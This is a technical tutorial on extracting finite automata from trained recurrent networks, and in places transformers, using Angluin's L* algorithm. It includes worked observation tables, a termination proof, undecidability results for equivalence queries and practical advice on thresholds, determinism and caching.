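# Extracting finite automata from trained recurrent networks with Angluin's L* algorithm

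## Automata, recurrent networks and learning by asking questions

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read in a vector of numbers called its hidden state. Engineers can train such a network to sort strings into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and it may do this almost without error, but nobody can tell from its weights what rule it follows. Automaton extraction tries to recover the rule as a finite automaton, a machine simple enough for a person to draw and for a program to check. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) does this with L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown language by asking questions about it, and uses the trained network to answer those questions.

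### Finite automata and regular languages

A string is a finite, possibly empty sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet $\Sigma$, and a language is any set of strings. The empty string is written ε. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, including one initial state and some accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The DFA starts in the initial state, reads the string from left to right, and accepts it if it ends in an accepting state. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it.

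Take the binary strings that never contain three 0s in a row, a language on which Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a small network. A DFA for it only has to keep track of how many 0s it has just read, and four states are enough:

| State | What the string so far looks like | Accepting? | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
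| $q_0$ (initial) | empty, or ends in 1 | yes | $q_1$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$ | ends in exactly one 0 | yes | $q_2$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_2$ | ends in exactly two 0s | yes | $q_3$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_3$ | has contained 000 | no | $q_3$ | $q_3$ |

The first three rows assume that 000 has not yet occurred. On the string 10010, the DFA passes through $q_0, q_1, q_2, q_0, q_1$ and accepts. On 100010, it enters $q_3$ at the fourth symbol and stays there.

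A five-state DFA for the same language could give the empty string its own state, separate from the state for strings that end in 1. The extra state would be redundant, because the DFA accepts the same continuations from either state. The minimal DFA is the one with the fewest states. All of its states are reachable, and no two are interchangeable in this way.

The same idea can be defined for a language without reference to a machine, which makes L\* possible. Two prefixes $u$ and $v$ are equivalent with respect to a language $L$ if, for every suffix $s$, the strings $us$ and $vs$ are either both in $L$ or both outside it. A suffix $s$ distinguishes $u$ and $v$ if exactly one of $us$ and $vs$ is in $L$. This is the usual terminology, which *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) also follows. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the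 1950s, $L$ is regular exactly when the equivalence relation sorts all strings into finitely many classes, and those classes are then the states of the minimal DFA. Reading symbol $a$ takes the class of $u$ to the class of $ua$. The class of ε is the initial state, and the accepting states are the classes whose members belong to $L$.

In the example, the suffix 00 distinguishes ε from 0, since 00 is in the language and 000 is not. The suffix 0 distinguishes 0 from 00, and the empty suffix distinguishes 000 from all three. No suffix distinguishes ε from 1 or 1001. This gives four classes, one for each row of the table.

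The language of balanced brackets is not regular. The suffix ")))" completes a balanced string after three opening brackets but not after any other number, so each depth of nesting forms its own class. There are infinitely many depths and a DFA has only finitely many states, so no DFA accepts exactly the balanced strings.

A single suffix can prove that two prefixes belong to different states, but no finite number of suffixes can prove, on its own, that they belong to the same one. This difference matters a good deal when a network answers the queries.

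### Recurrent networks as acceptors

A recurrent acceptor has three parts, which Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, write as a triple: an initial vector $h_0$ of $d$ real numbers, a transition function $g(h, x)$ that turns the current vector and the next symbol into a new vector, and a decision function $f(h)$ that turns a vector into accept or reject. To classify a string $x_1 \dots x_n$, the network computes

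$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, n,$$

and returns $f(h_n)$. Each symbol enters as a vector, for instance one with a single 1 in the position reserved for that symbol. In the oldest common design, the Elman network, $g(h,x) = \tanh(W^x x + W^h h + b)$, and training adjusts the two matrices and the vector $b$. The later LSTM and GRU designs add gates that control how much of the old vector survives each step. For extraction the design matters less than one might expect. Weiss and colleagues, in the extended version of their paper, treat $g$ and $f$ as black boxes and simply join all the vectors that a network carries forward, from every layer and from an LSTM's separate memory, into one long $h$.

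Set beside the DFA, the parts line up: $h_0$ is the initial state, $g$ the transition function, and $f$ marks the accepting states. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, covers both with one definition, a "sequential machine" whose states may form any set whatever, and a DFA is then the case in which that set is finite. A network's states are points in $d$-dimensional space. Two strings that lead to the same DFA state will usually leave the network at two different points, perhaps very close together, and nothing stops each new string from reaching a point that no earlier string has reached. (On a real computer the numbers have limited precision, so the points are finite in number. But a hundred 32-bit numbers have $2^{3200}$ bit patterns, which is no practical help.)

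The network may still behave like a small DFA if its vectors fall into groups that $g$ and $f$ treat alike. Omlin and Giles plotted the hidden states of their four-neuron network for the no-000 language and found clusters. But some recurrent designs can count, as Weiss and colleagues point out, and possibly no DFA fully describes the behaviour of such a network. They therefore aim to find a DFA that classifies strings in a way "observably equivalent" to the network, and call exact equality a much harder goal.

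Extraction aims to recover the network's language, which is the set of strings the network accepts, mistakes included. This can differ widely from the intended language, the set of strings its trainers wanted it to accept, even after the network has learned to classify its training strings correctly. Omlin and Giles measured the difference by training networks of eight neurons on strings labelled by a randomly generated ten-state DFA, adding strings in stages with the aim of getting every training string right. With 1,000 training strings, the networks misclassified, on average, 0.84% of all strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.61% of random strings of length 100. With 300 training strings, the figures were 9.74% and 26.23%. A faithful extraction from one of these networks should not return the ten-state DFA, because the network accepts a different language.

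A counterexample is a string that the network and the current hypothesis (the automaton proposed so far) classify differently, while a misclassified string is one that the network and the intended language classify differently. Suppose the hypothesis is a single state that accepts everything, and the network correctly rejects 000. Then 000 is a counterexample but is not misclassified. Now suppose the hypothesis is the correct four-state DFA, but the network wrongly accepts the string of forty 1s followed by 000. That string is both a counterexample and misclassified. If L\* then builds the error into its next hypothesis, the string is no longer a counterexample but is still misclassified.

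### A learner and a teacher

In Angluin's setting, a learner tries to identify a regular language $L$, knowing only its alphabet. A teacher answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular string is in $L$. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete DFA as a hypothesis and asks whether it accepts exactly $L$. If it does not, the teacher must return a counterexample. A teacher who can answer both kinds of query is called "minimally adequate".

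L\* records the answers to its membership queries in an observation table, with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns. If a suffix distinguishes two prefixes, the prefixes must lead to different states. Once the table determines every transition, L\* builds a hypothesis automaton from it and makes an equivalence query. Each counterexample adds at least one state. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* apply L\* to the language of strings of a's and b's in which the number of b's leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. The first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything, so the teacher returns bbb. The second has two states and still rejects everything, so bbb is again a counterexample. The third has four states and is correct. In general, the number of queries grows polynomially with the number of states of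 the minimal DFA and the length of the longest counterexample.

Equivalence queries will turn out to be the computationally demanding part, but the learner cannot work efficiently without them. For example, if a language contains only one string, a binary string of length 20, its minimal DFA has just 22 states, yet each failed membership query rules out at most one of 1,048,576 candidates. Knowing the number of states in advance would not help. Equivalence queries alone are not enough either, because no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every DFA from them.

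When a trained network serves as the teacher, membership queries take very little computation. The experimenter feeds the string through $g$, applies $f$ to the last vector, and records the result. This answer is always correct for the network's language, which is by definition the set of strings the network accepts, but it can be wrong for the *intended* language. The learner never needs to see a hidden vector, because the Myhill–Nerode classes depend only on prefixes, suffixes and whether the network accepts the strings they form together.

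### Why equivalence is hard

An equivalence query is routine for two DFAs. A program steps through both machines together, records each pair of states it reaches, and stops when it finds no new pairs. If no pair combines an accepting state with a rejecting one, the two languages are the same. If one of the machines is a recurrent network, the program may keep finding new pairs and never stop.

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that equivalence between recurrent language models with ReLU activation, $\max(0, x)$, and probabilistic automata is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether the two assign the same weight to every string. The proof starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops.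 No algorithm can solve it. Given a program and an input, they build a network whose hidden units simulate the run step by step as the network reads symbols. One unit stays at 0 while the simulated program is running and switches to 1 when it halts. They set up this network and a one-state automaton to assign the same weights to all strings if and only if the program never halts. An algorithm for equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem.

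The construction also works for accept-or-reject networks. If $f$ accepts exactly when the halting unit is at 1, the network accepts no strings if and only if the program never halts, so it is undecidable whether the network is equivalent even to the DFA that rejects everything. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) had already given a similar proof for a pair of recurrent networks.

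The simulation stores an entire stack of symbols as a fraction in a single hidden unit, so it needs numbers of unlimited precision. An actual trained network has fixed precision, so it is strictly speaking a very large DFA, and its equivalence with a small one is decidable in principle. This helps little in practice because there are so many possible bit patterns. Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that a related problem, approximating the largest difference in weight between a network and a probabilistic automaton, is NP-hard even over a finite set of strings, and their argument extends to LSTMs and to finite precision. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may still be easy to check, but they rule out a general-purpose exact teacher.

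Everyone who runs L\* on a network therefore replaces the equivalence query with an approximate search for counterexamples. Running the network once on a string confirms whether it is a real counterexample, so the search can err only by missing one. When it finds nothing, the hypothesis may be right, or it may be wrong about a string the search didn't try, such as a single password that the network accepts.

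### Before and after 2018

Earlier researchers started from the hidden states. Omlin and Giles cut the range of each of $N$ neurons into $q$ equal intervals, which divides the hidden-state space into $q^N$ boxes, and treated each box that the network visited as one state. They explored breadth-first from the initial vector and used the first vector to land in each box to represent the whole box. Different values of $q$ could yield different DFAs, several of which might fit the training data, so they needed a heuristic to choose among them. This is workable with eight neurons, but with hundreds even $q = 2$ gives more boxes than any computer could store. Others grouped sampled vectors with clustering algorithms such as k-means, which kept the automata smaller but still fixed the division before extraction began and could not detect when it was too coarse. In *A Machine Learning Method for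 Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2004), Vahed and Omlin dropped the hidden states and inferred DFAs from the network's input-output behaviour, arguing that the shortcuts in cluster analysis could reduce fidelity. Weiss and colleagues, in work first posted in 2017, used L\* to choose which strings to try. They kept a division of the hidden states only to help answer equivalence queries, started it from a single region, and split a region only when a concrete string had shown it to be too coarse. To their knowledge, nobody had applied exact learning to a given recurrent network before.

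Later work has mostly varied the equivalence test or widened the class of machines. Wickramasinghe and colleagues keep the scheme but divide the hidden states with hyperplanes, which take less computation than the classifiers that Weiss and colleagues fitted. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extend the approach from regular languages to nested ones, such as balanced brackets, and from recurrent networks to transformers. They use only the acceptor's yes-or-no answers and look for counterexamples by random sampling. For one transformer trained on balanced brackets, a learner that queried only well-matched strings, and assumed that the transformer rejected the rest, produced an automaton with 2 states. When the learner also queried ill-matched strings, some of which the transformer accepted, the automaton grew to 53 states.

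## Running L* step by step

The learner's part of L* is bookkeeping, whatever equivalence test the teacher uses, and a person can do it with pencil and paper for a small language. Angluin's 1987 version is the easiest to run by hand, and *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification* (Easwaran, 2005) gives pseudocode for it. Later versions mostly change what the learner does with a counterexample.

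### The observation table

L\* maintains two finite sets of strings. The set $S$ contains prefixes, which lead to candidate states, and the set $E$ contains suffixes, which serve as experiments for telling those states apart. At the start each set contains only ε. The observation table has a column for every string in $E$. It has a row for every string in $S$, and also for every string that extends a member of $S$ by one symbol. This second group is written $S\Sigma$, and it supplies the transitions. (A string can belong to both groups, in which case it needs only one row.)

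The entry in row $s$ and column $e$ is 1 if the network accepts the string $se$ and 0 if it rejects it. Filling a cell takes one membership query, unless the learner has already asked about the same string. This happens often because different cells can produce the same string. For example, 0 followed by 00 is the same string as 00 followed by 0. The notation $\mathrm{row}(s)$ stands for the list of entries in row $s$.

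Strings with different rows must lead to different states. The algorithm's only guess is that strings with the same row lead to the same state. A suffix outside $E$ might still distinguish them, so L\* treats them as one state only until an answer shows otherwise.

Before L\* can build an automaton, the table has to be closed and consistent. It is closed if every row in the $S\Sigma$ part also appears in the $S$ part. If it isn't closed, then for some string $s$ in $S$ and symbol $a$, $\mathrm{row}(sa)$ matches no existing state, so the transition from $s$ on $a$ has no target. L\* then moves $sa$ into $S$ as a new state and adds rows for its one-symbol extensions.

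The table is consistent if, whenever two strings $s_1$ and $s_2$ in $S$ have the same row, $s_1a$ and $s_2a$ also have the same row for every symbol $a$. If the table isn't consistent, a single state would need two different next states for the same symbol. If the rows for $s_1a$ and $s_2a$ differ in column $e$, the suffix $ae$ distinguishes $s_1$ from $s_2$, so L\* adds $ae$ to $E$, which splits the state in two.

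Once the table passes both checks, L\* reads the hypothesis off it:

- The states are the distinct rows of $S$, and the initial state is $\mathrm{row}(ε)$.
- A state is accepting if its row has a 1 in column ε.
- From $\mathrm{row}(s)$, the symbol $a$ leads to $\mathrm{row}(sa)$.

Several strings in $S$ may share a row. Björklund, Björklund and Martens explain in *Learning Algorithms* that consistency makes the last rule give the same result for all of them, and closedness ensures that this result is a state. Any of these strings can serve as the state's access string.

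It matters that the learner can fill every cell of the table by putting membership queries to the network. E. Mark Gold had earlier built automata from similar tables, but he had to fill them from a given sample of labelled strings. If the sample left a gap, his procedure fell back on an automaton that accepted only the positive examples. Finding the smallest DFA that fits a given sample is NP-complete in general, and Easwaran presents a proof that traces the difficulty to the gaps, since even deciding whether they can be filled so that the table is closed is NP-complete.

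### A run on the strings without 000

The language of binary strings that never contain 000 is a good test case because people have trained real networks on it. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU network on 2,911 strings, of which 1,525 were in the language. The network classified all their held-out strings correctly, and their extraction procedure found and accepted the right automaton in under two seconds. We will run L* by hand, assuming that the network accepts exactly this language and that the teacher answers equivalence queries correctly. The learner starts with only the alphabet, {0, 1}.

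It begins with $S = E = \{ε\}$ and asks about three strings.

| String | In $S$? | ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | 1 |
| 0 | no | 1 |
| 1 | no | 1 |

All three rows are the same, so the table is closed. It is also consistent, because $S$ contains only one string. The hypothesis has one state, which is accepting and returns to itself on both symbols, so it accepts every string. L\* makes its first equivalence query, and the teacher returns the counterexample 000.

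L\* now adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to $S$, which becomes {ε, 0, 00, 000}. The new rows require answers for six more strings, for a total of nine.

| String | In $S$? | ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | 1 |
| 0 | yes | 1 |
| 00 | yes | 1 |
| 000 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | no | 1 |
| 01 | no | 1 |
| 001 | no | 1 |
| 0000 | no | 0 |
| 0001 | no | 0 |

The table is closed, since both possible rows appear in the $S$ part, but it is not consistent. The strings ε and 00 have the same row, yet adding a 0 to each gives 0, which the network accepts, and 000, which it rejects. These extensions differ in column ε, so the learner adds a column for the suffix 0 followed by ε, which is just 0. To fill it, the learner has to ask about five new strings: 10, 010, 0010, 00000 and 00010.

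| String | In $S$? | ε | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 00 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 000 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 0000 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 0001 | no | 0 | 0 |

This separates 00 from ε, but ε and 0 still have the same row. Appending 0 to each gives 0 and 00, whose rows are 11 and 10. These rows differ in column 0, so L\* adds the suffix 00. That takes another five queries: 100, 0100, 00100, 000000 and 000100.

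| String | In $S$? | ε | 0 | 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0000 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0001 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four strings in $S$ now have different rows, so the table is consistent. Every row in the lower part matches one in the upper part, so the table is also closed. The hypothesis has four states.

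| State | Access string | Accepting? | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | ε | yes | 110 | 111 |
| 110 | 0 | yes | 100 | 111 |
| 100 | 00 | yes | 000 | 111 |
| 000 | 000 | no | 000 | 000 |

This is the minimal DFA for the language, with each state named by its row. For this language, the number of 1s in a name is how many more consecutive 0s it would take to produce 000. The teacher answers yes to the second equivalence query, and L\* stops.

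The final table has 27 cells but only 19 distinct strings, so the run takes 19 membership queries and two equivalence queries. One of the membership queries is unnecessary, because the first hypothesis accepted 000 and the teacher's counterexample already showed that the network rejects it. The learner never asks about most of the 127 binary strings of up to six symbols. The 19 answers would also fit a network that additionally rejects 1111111, and only the teacher's yes to the final equivalence query rules that out.

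Closedness never failed in this run. It does fail in an example that Björklund and colleagues work through, on the strings of a's and b's whose second-to-last symbol is b. The first hypothesis rejects everything, and the teacher returns ba. L\* adds b and ba to $S$, finds that ε and b have the same row but behave differently after an a, and adds the suffix a:

| String | In $S$? | ε | a |
|---|---|---|---|
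| ε | yes | 0 | 0 |
| b | yes | 0 | 1 |
| ba | yes | 1 | 0 |
| a | no | 0 | 0 |
| bb | no | 1 | 1 |
| baa | no | 0 | 0 |
| bab | no | 0 | 1 |

No string in $S$ has the row 11, so the transition from b on a second b has no destination. L\* moves bb into $S$ and fills in the rows for bba and bbb, which gives the correct four-state automaton. L\* found the state for bb even though that string is not part of the counterexample, so a single counterexample can lead to several new states.

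### Why L\* ends on a regular language

If the network's language is regular, its minimal DFA has $n$ states, and the teacher always answers correctly, then L\* needs at most $n$ equivalence queries. The proof relies on every prefix of a string in $S$ also being in $S$, and every suffix of a string in $E$ also being in $E$. Both properties of the table hold at the start, and each of L\*'s additions preserves them.

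Let $H$ be the hypothesis built from a closed and consistent table with $k$ distinct rows in $S$. We first show, by induction on suffix length, that $H$ agrees with every cell. After reading a row label $s$, $H$ is in state $\mathrm{row}(s)$. This is true of ε by definition, and each further symbol follows the transition rule. So $H$ agrees with column ε. For a longer suffix $ae'$, closedness supplies a string $s'$ in $S$ with the same row as $s$. $H$ is in the same state after $s$ and $s'$, so it accepts both $sae'$ and $s'ae'$ or rejects both. The table's entry for $s'ae'$ is in row $s'a$ and column $e'$, where $H$ agrees with the table by induction. The table has the same entry for $sae'$ because $s$ and $s'$ have the same row, so $H$ agrees with that cell too.

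No smaller automaton agrees with the table. If two strings have different rows, the network accepts one and rejects the other when a certain suffix is appended to both. An automaton that agrees with the table must therefore be in different states after reading the two strings, so it needs at least $k$ states, one for each distinct row.

The argument also needs the slightly stronger fact that $H$ is the *only* automaton with $k$ states that agrees with the table, apart from renaming the states. Easwaran refers the reader to Angluin for this part. *Learning Nominal Automata* (2016), which extends L\* to certain infinite alphabets, adapts her proof by mapping the states of another such automaton to rows. For ordinary DFAs, the mapping works as follows. Let $M$ be any automaton with exactly $k$ states that agrees with the table. Strings with different rows take $M$ to different states, and there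 are $k$ different rows, so each state of $M$ corresponds to exactly one row. The initial state corresponds to $\mathrm{row}(ε)$. If a state corresponds to $\mathrm{row}(s)$, the symbol $a$ takes $M$ to the state for $\mathrm{row}(sa)$, just as in $H$. The accepting states also match, because ε is in $E$. So $M$ is the same as $H$ except for the names of its states.

Suppose the teacher returns a true counterexample $t$. L\* adds $t$ and its prefixes to $S$, repairs the table, and builds a new hypothesis $H'$. The new table contains the old one, so $H'$ also agrees with the old table and has at least $k$ states. If it had exactly $k$ states, it would be $H$. But $t$ is now in the table, so $H'$ classifies $t$ as the network does, whereas $H$ does not. Hence $H'$ has at least $k+1$ states.

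Strings with different rows belong to different Myhill–Nerode classes, and there are only $n$ of these, so no hypothesis can have more than $n$ states. Each hypothesis has more states than the last, so there are at most $n$ hypotheses. The minimal DFA has $n$ states and agrees with the table, so a hypothesis that reaches $n$ states must be the same DFA and is therefore correct. This means at most $n-1$ hypotheses are wrong.

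L\* cannot loop forever between equivalence queries either. Each repair adds a row or a column and raises the number of distinct rows in $S$ by at least one, so a whole run includes at most $n-1$ repairs.

L\* often uses fewer equivalence queries than the bound allows. The run on strings without 000 took two where the theorem allows four, and the counting example in the University of Oxford lecture notes, which also has four states, took three. The number of membership queries also depends on the length of the counterexamples and on how the learner uses them. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) uses the proof assistant Agda to verify a query bound for L#, a later relative of L\*.

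### What changes when the teacher is a network

The proof assumes that the same string always gets the same answer, that the language is regular, and that the teacher accepts a hypothesis only if it is correct. A deterministic network satisfies the first assumption. The other two may fail, and each failure invalidates a different part of the proof.

If the network's language is not regular, most of the argument still holds. The parts about agreement, minimality and growth depend only on the table, so every hypothesis is still the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far, and every true counterexample still leads to a larger hypothesis. With a fixed set of suffixes there are at most $2^{|E|}$ different rows, so closedness can fail only finitely often before L\* has to add a column. Each new column separates two strings in $S$ that had shared a row, and the strings that L\* adds for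 closedness never share a row with an older one, so L\* can add only finitely many columns between hypotheses. L\* therefore always reaches another hypothesis. But the number of states is no longer bounded by $n$, so L\* never terminates if the teacher always answers correctly. For networks trained on balanced brackets, for example, Weiss and colleagues got a series of automata that were correct to greater and greater depths of nesting. Fixed-precision arithmetic restores a bound in theory, but it is too large for any run to reach.

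A false yes does more damage, because L\* has no other evidence that its answer is right. It stops when the teacher accepts a hypothesis, and the usual proof of correctness consists of little more than this fact. If the teacher in the run above had tried only strings of up to two symbols, it would have found no counterexample to the first hypothesis, and L\* would have returned the one-state automaton that accepts every string.

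In some settings, a program can answer equivalence queries exactly. Khodier, Schaeffer and Shallit (2025), in *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic*, use Angluin's algorithm to build automata that answer questions about certain infinite sequences, such as whether the $n$ symbols starting at position $i$ match those starting at position $j$. Apart from some conditions on how the numbers are written, such an automaton is correct if it gives the right answer for $n = 0$ and if its answer for $n+1$ always follows properly from its answer for $n$. A program can check both conditions, and if one fails, the check leads to a counterexample. Building these automata directly can require far larger intermediate ones. For one sequence, the direct method had to go through an automaton with 323,831,403 states to arrive at one with 26.

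A trained network has no such formula to check a hypothesis against. Fica and Otop (2025) point out in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* that people who learn models of smart cards or of internet protocols such as TCP and SSH face the same difficulty. They can answer membership queries by running the system, but they can only approximate the answers to equivalence queries.

The proof also shows that a hypothesis never has more states than the minimal DFA for the network's language, and has equally many only if it is correct. So when a teacher wrongly accepts a hypothesis, the automaton that L\* returns always has too few states. Weiss and colleagues report what looks like an example. They trained an LSTM network on a language with a five-state minimal DFA, and their equivalence test accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

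An automaton that is larger than expected is also informative, even if the run did not finish. In the same experiments, L* produced a 155-state hypothesis from a GRU network trained on a ten-state language before the 30-second limit ran out. Since the membership answers came from the network, the network's language has at least 155 Myhill–Nerode classes and cannot be the language it was trained to accept.

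## Setting up the network to answer membership queries

Counting the classes of a network's language makes sense only if every string has one definite answer. A trained network outputs scores instead, and the score for the same string can vary slightly between runs. Before starting L\*, the experimenter has to decide how to feed strings to the network and how to turn each score into a yes or a no. Some of these choices change the language L\* finds.

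### Feeding in the strings

*Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) reduces the interface to two operations. A reset returns the hidden state to its initial value before each string, and a step feeds in one symbol, encoded as in training. If the software cannot step through a string, the experimenter passes in the whole string.

L\* also needs the alphabet, and a large one requires many membership queries because every string in $S$ needs an extension row for each symbol. With ten strings in $S$ and five columns, a binary alphabet gives about 100 cells in the lower part of the table. The network that Weiss and colleagues trained on email addresses has 38 input symbols, which would give about 1,900. Symbols that ought to make no difference may still affect the network's output, so dropping them is risky. In one of Weiss and colleagues'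 bracket languages, letters may appear anywhere without affecting the balance, but the network trained on it accepted a badly nested string containing the letter a, and its mistake appears to begin at that letter.

The first query is about the empty string. A recurrent network can always answer it, since the experimenter can apply $f$ to $h_0$. A transformer needs at least one input, because it relates all the positions in a string to one another and has no running state. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) put a special symbol in front of every string so that their transformers could learn an output for the start state.

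### The threshold and the scores near it

If the network outputs a single score between 0 and 1, $f$ usually accepts a string when its score is at least 0.5. A string that scores 0.48 is outside the network's language at this threshold but inside it at 0.4, so changing the threshold during a run would invalidate the observation table.

L\* records scores of 0.501 and 0.999 as the same answer. If a score of 0.499 puts a 0 where an otherwise identical row has a 1, the hypothesis gains a state. That state is correct for the network with this threshold, but the distinction may hardly matter. Keeping the scores alongside the answers shows which states depend on scores close to the threshold.

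Ordinary L\* does not work if borderline cells are left blank. A row with entries 1 and blank is compatible with both 11 and 10, which represent different states, so L\* cannot assign the row to a state. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) presents a learner that accepts "don't care" answers and looks for a smallest DFA that fits the rest. One could give this answer for every score between, say, 0.45 and 0.55. The automaton might well be smaller, but it would describe the network only on strings that score outside that band.

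### Getting the same answer twice

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero, and Weiss and colleagues used it at a rate of 0.1 for many of their networks. The experimenter must switch it off before extraction. If it stays on, two cells for the same string may get different entries, and no DFA can match both. The teacher might also return a counterexample that gets a different answer when L\* adds it to the table, and L\* could then propose the same hypothesis again.

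Rounding is a smaller source of variation. As PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) explains, single-precision numbers carry about seven decimal digits, and the order of additions affects the result. In single precision, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $1 + (10^8 - 10^8)$ gives 1. Running many strings together in a batch can change this order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a test of matrix multiplication with cuBLAS, a standard library for graphics processors. On every processor and matrix shape tested, the result for one input differed from its result when run alone at eleven of the twelve batch sizes.

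Such a rounding difference changes an answer only if the score is very close to the threshold, but a recurrent network carries rounding errors from each step into the next, so they may grow on long strings. The simplest precaution is to run one string at a time on the same machine. Batching is much faster, and some routines give results that do not depend on the batch size. According to *DiFR* (2025), these routines give identical results as long as the model, software and device stay the same.

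Storing the first answer to each query also guarantees consistency, but it makes any random error in that answer permanent. *CEDAR* (2026) uses a large language model to answer membership queries and allows for errors in its answers. The learner reconciles inconsistent answers to repeated queries in the store, and corrects systematic errors using counterexamples found by trying out the automaton.

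### Saving computation

Caching the answers also saves work, which is why the 27-cell table for the strings without 000 took only 19 queries. Caching hidden states saves more. If the network has already read 0001, the experimenter can keep the hidden state it reached and get the answer for 00010 with one more step.

| Method | Network steps for the final table |
|---|---|
| Run every cell from the beginning | 87 |
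| Run each distinct string once | 63 |
| Also resume from stored hidden states | 18 |

The last figure is low because every prefix of the 19 strings is also one of the 19, so each non-empty string takes only one step. However, storing the states uses memory. A state of one hundred 32-bit numbers takes 400 bytes, so a million states take 400 megabytes.

This saving matters most when the automaton becomes large. Weiss and colleagues ran extractions with a 1,000-second limit on networks that had learned their languages poorly. In each run, a single hypothesis update took at least 314 seconds, with L\* making many membership queries, while equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average.

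### What training teaches a network about prefixes

L\* queries incomplete strings from the start, because $S$ contains every prefix of its members. Whether the network can classify them depends on its training. For the small regular languages, Weiss and colleagues trained their networks to give the correct output after every prefix of every training string. A 100-symbol string then supplies 100 labelled examples, or 101 with the empty string. For brackets and email addresses, they trained on whole strings only. The valid address ab@c.com then supplies one label, which doesn't teach the network to reject ab@c. The network has to learn that from the negative examples, which were random strings and altered versions of valid ones.

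Training on every prefix of valid strings does not teach a network to recognize dead prefixes, which no continuation can make acceptable, because they never occur in valid strings. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers on valid strings from several languages, including the language of strings made up only of 1s. Any 0 makes a prefix dead in that language, but the transformers had never seen one. On long test strings, their accuracy over the last ten positions was zero. The extracted automata matched the transformers perfectly on the same positions and lacked the state for dead prefixes. For two languages without dead prefixes, the same training worked, and extraction recovered the intended automaton in all six runs.

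### Turning a next-token model into an acceptor

A language model is normally trained on valid strings only, and it doesn't output a decision at all. After each prefix $w$, it gives a probability $P(\sigma \mid w)$ for every possible next token $\sigma$, including an end marker. Weiss and colleagues turn it into an acceptor by choosing a threshold $t$ and accepting $w_1 \dots w_n$ exactly when

$$P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}) \ge t \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n, \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{end} \mid w_1 \dots w_n) \ge t.$$

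In practice, they add one artificial rejecting state. The network enters this state at the first token with a probability below $t$ and stays there. In every other state, $f$ only checks the probability of the end marker.

A threshold $t$ on the probability of the whole string would be unsuitable because the resulting language would always be finite. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most $1/t$ strings could reach the threshold.

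Suppose a model over the tokens a, b and c bases its predictions only on the last token:

| After | a | b | c | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| a | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| b | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| c | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

For the string abc, the relevant probabilities are 0.60, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.90. The smallest is 0.30, so the acceptor accepts abc for any $t$ up to 0.30. Three thresholds give three different languages:

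| $t$ | Accepted strings | States in the minimal DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | one or more a's; any number of a's, then b or bc | 5 |
| 0.2 | any number of a's, then b or bc | 4 |
| 0.4 | ab only | 4 |

Raising $t$ can only remove strings from the language. At $t = 0.2$ the string a is excluded because the model ends a string after an a with probability only 0.15. At $t = 0.4$ the language is finite.

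No value of $t$ is right for every model. If many tokens are legitimate at some point, they split the probability, and a high threshold will exclude some. Weiss and colleagues used 0.1 for strings of a's followed by equally many b's, and 0.01 for a language with three kinds of bracket and three neutral letters. With the bracket model, L\* produced an automaton that rejected the empty string, although the empty string is balanced. The training strings had between 1 and 100 symbols, which would explain why the model gave so little probability to ending immediately.

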